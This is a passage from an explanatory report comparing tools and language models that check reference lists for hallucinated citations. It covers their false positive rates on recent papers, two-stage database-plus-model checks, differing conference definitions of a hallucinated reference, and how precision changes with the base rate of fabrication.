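Checkers are least reliable on new work. Kim and colleagues gave twelve models 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, and eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59% and 89% of the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 7% and 12%. Fifteen of 18 checkers wrongly flagged all 35 genuine preprints from February 2026.

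A model working from memory cannot easily distinguish a paper that does not exist from one that appeared after its training. Many models also seem to get the date wrong. In a test with biomedical papers from 2026, 89% of the false alarms came with an explanation involving the date, such as that 2026 was in the future. The standard prompt did not give the current date, so adding it might prevent many of these errors, though the study did not test this.

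They tested a reminder that the model has a training cutoff and should say "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then stopped wrongly flagging the recent references, but only because it abstained on 94% of them. It also abstained on 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, abstaining on 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones.

A search can miss a real paper if it is new. Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. arXiv lists its own preprints immediately, but a paper that has just appeared in a journal may not be in any of the four. A checker could send recent papers without a record to a person instead of flagging them as fabricated.

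### A program first, then a model

One way to reduce false alarms is to settle the clear cases with fixed rules and use a language model only for the rest. Kim and colleagues tried this with bibtex-updater, a program that searches several databases and compares each field. It accepted 498 of the 1,119 references, flagged 384 and passed 237 to a model that could run at most five lookups per reference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage and every unresolved reference counted as flagged, the check caught 99.0% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine references.

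This result is an upper bound. Patrik Reizinger, one of HALLMARK's creators, developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the program's checks partly match the benchmark's error types. The researchers also included a reference as genuine only if at least two databases contained its title, which favours any program that searches databases.

The second stage contributed very little here. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 151 of the 237 uncertain references, left 84 unresolved and cleared only two. If the program had flagged all 237 without consulting a model, there would have been 621 flags instead of 619, with nearly the same error rates.

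The second stage was more useful on 152 genuine biomedical papers from 2021–2023. bibtex-updater returned a verdict for only 29% of them, so flagging every uncertain case would have wrongly flagged at least 71%. When Sonnet 4.6 examined the uncertain cases, the false positive rate was 18.9%. A second stage is therefore most useful when many genuine references are hard to find, which is often true in fields with many books, theses or reports.

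### Five tools on 104 references

An independent test was less favourable to the tools that authors and editors can download. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on three documents with 71 genuine and 33 problematic references, which they had verified by hand. One was the tool described in *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), which searches databases in sequence and scores each match by text similarity.

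| Tool | Problems caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the genuine references than of the problematic ones, so its flags were not useful on these documents. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' limitations to errors in reading PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in the databases and restrictions on access. They advise checking every flag by hand.

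The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. HalRef is also designed for papers in a particular conference's format, so it may do better on those. But the false positive rates of 28% to 75% are much closer to those of the weaker checkers in HALLMARK than to the two-stage check's 3.7%.

### Is a real paper with the wrong venue a hallucination?

A checker's ranking also depends on which errors it is meant to catch. The researchers acknowledge that in four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work exists and only its description is wrong: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, missing co-authors, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These four types make up about a quarter of the errors.

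Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers under three definitions on a second set of 831 references. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one no better than chance.

| How the four types count | Two-stage check | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| As errors to catch | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| As genuine references | 0.668 | 0.688 |

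The two-stage check clearly leads under the first two definitions but falls behind under the third because it flags nearly all of these real papers. Both rankings are valid. An editor correcting a reference list wants to find every error, but a conference chair looking for invented papers does not want to reject an author over a wrong venue.

Conferences disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. They explicitly exclude references with a wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and ACL gave no definition. Researchers' definitions are not always consistent. *CiteAudit* describes hallucinated citations as entirely fabricated, in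 contrast to ordinary mistakes, but its benchmark also counts a real paper cited with the wrong venue as hallucinated.

ICML's rule is much narrower than any of HALLMARK's three definitions. The benchmark creates several of its other ten types by changing one detail of a real reference, such as the DOI, year or authors, so a document with the right title still exists. Under ICML's rule, the number of hallucinated references in *Testing Our Foundations* could fall from 30 to 13, because the other 17 have real titles.

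### Filters that need no database

Kim and colleagues, like the toolmakers, compare references with outside records or with a model's memory. Naser used the output of the ten models in the audit to look for signals in the references themselves that are easier to check.

If a model remembers a real paper, other models probably remember it too, but an invented title can vary each time. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% from three or more. Repeating the request to one model showed a similar pattern. Of the references that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

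These percentages may be too high for references written from memory. In part of the audit, each model chose papers from a supplied list. Given the same list, different models would often choose the same real papers, and so would one model asked repeatedly. If Naser's agreement figures include these choices, as the overall fabrication rates seem to, they partly reflect the lists. Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, probably because of overlapping training data.

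Both filters discard real papers that few models know. Suppose ten models produce 1,000 different titles, of which 800 come from one model, 100 from two and 100 from three or more. At Naser's rates, the number of real papers in each group is:

| Models that gave the title | Titles | Real papers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 800 | 132 |
| Two | 100 | 87 |
| Three or more | 100 | 96 |

Keeping only the last group leaves a list that is 96% real, but it discards 219 of the 315 real papers. The actual group sizes are unpublished, so the loss could be larger or smaller. The discarded papers would tend to be specialised, recent or rarely cited, and a researcher may need help finding those. The filter is better suited to a student who wants a few standard works.

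Naser's third method is a classifier that uses 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the form of the DOI. To test it on an unfamiliar model, Naser trained it on references from nine models and applied it to those from a tenth. Across the held-out models, the AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. An AUROC of 0.834 means that, given one real and one hallucinated reference, the classifier ranks them in the wrong order about one time in six.

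The hallucinated references had fewer authors on average (1.81, compared with 2.07), and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. The hallucinated references were also dated slightly more recently. The classifier would therefore be more likely to reject a genuine article published last year by a single philosopher than a ten-author medical paper from 2012.

The classifier may also be partly predicting bad formatting rather than whether a paper exists. Naser's labels come from a match score that includes authors and year, so a real paper with badly formatted authors is more likely to be labeled hallucinated. The classifier takes very little compute, and Naser estimates that it could eliminate 40–60% of database lookups, but a low score is a reason to look up a reference rather than delete it.

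### The same checker at two base rates

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a detection rate of 0.476 and a false positive rate of 0.050. Kim and colleagues use a base rate of 2% for conference submissions, which gives a precision of

0.476 × 0.02 / (0.476 × 0.02 + 0.050 × 0.98) = 0.16

Now suppose the references come straight from a chatbot and 41.7% are fabricated, the overall rate in Naser's audit:

0.476 × 0.417 / (0.476 × 0.417 + 0.050 × 0.583) = 0.87

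About one in six of the same checker's flags are correct in the first case, and about seven in eight in the second. The table also includes 0.2%, a rough figure for published papers, and 17.4%, the rate at Naser's looser cut-off.

| Checker | 0.2% | 2% | 17.4% | 41.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 16% | 67% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 10% | 55% | 80% |
| DOI lookup | 1% | 9% | 52% | 78% |
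| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 0.4% | 4% | 30% | 59% |

The lower of Naser's two rates is probably more accurate. A model with web search checked 75 references with scores from 65 to 79 and classified 71 as genuine. The 2% rate may be too high for submissions, because Kim and colleagues report a rate indistinguishable from zero on real submissions.

All these figures assume that a checker's error rates carry over from HALLMARK to other references. That is the weakest part of the calculation, for three reasons:

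- HALLMARK's references are mostly to machine learning papers, and most of its errors are artificial. Chatbots may make errors that are easier or harder to catch.
- Naser and Kim and colleagues define a hallucinated reference differently, so the base rate and the detection rate do not describe quite the same errors.
- Error rates change with the age of the papers. On the papers from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate was 62.6% and its false positive rate was 25.0%. With those rates, its precision is 5% at a base rate of 2% and 64% at 41.7%.

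A checker with high precision can also leave many fabricated references in the list. If 417 of 1,000 references are fabricated, Gemini 2.5 Pro removes about 198 of them, along with 29 genuine ones. Of the references that remain, 28% are fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removes 382 fabricated references and 94 genuine ones, which leaves a list that is 7% fabricated. A chatbot user who wants a clean list is better off with Sonnet 4.6, even though more of its flags are wrong.

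### Before the answer or after it

The two safeguards use different information and allow different responses:

| | Prompt-stage detection | Output-side verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The request and, for a probe, the model's internal state | The finished references and outside records |
| What it produces | One risk score for the request | A verdict on each reference |
| Computing cost | Milliseconds | About 1 to 11 seconds per reference, plus up to about $6 per 1,000 references |
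| Typical errors | Flags safe requests; often fails on unfamiliar kinds of question | Misses wrong authors and altered titles; flags new or poorly indexed papers |
| What the system can do | Search first, warn the user, use another model or decline | Correct or remove a reference, or send it to a person |

The costs in the last column come mainly from Kim and colleagues, who estimate about $3 per 1,000 references for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $5.60 for GPT-5.1 with database tools. Human review of the flags costs far more. A large conference might receive 10,000 papers with 50 references each. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 29,000 of those 500,000 references, 24,500 of them wrongly. The model would cost under $2,000, but reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take about 2,400 hours.

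Errors also have more serious consequences at a conference than in a chatbot. A needless search delays a chatbot user by a few seconds, and a wrongly removed reference leaves them with one fewer source, but an author may lose a publication if a conference treats a flag as proof. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that a person make the decision, that each flag list the databases searched and what they returned, and that authors be able to clear a flag just by supplying a valid record.

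The safeguards can also work together, because a good prompt-stage detector raises the base rate for the checker that follows it. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated. Risky requests produced 300 of the references, and 125 of those are fabricated, or 41.7%. The other 75 fabrications are spread over the remaining 9,700 references. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker, the results are:

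| References checked | Number checked | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Only those from risky requests, perfectly identified | 300 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Only those from requests flagged with HalluciBot's error rates | 5,181 | 67 | 252 | 21% |

A perfect detector would eliminate nearly all the false alarms, and the checker would still catch 60 of the 95 fabrications it could catch without one. HalluciBot flags about half of all safe requests, so using it would raise the checker's precision only from 16% to 21%, and the checker would miss 28 of the 95. With a detector that weak, a developer would do better to check every reference and work on reducing the checker's false positive rate.
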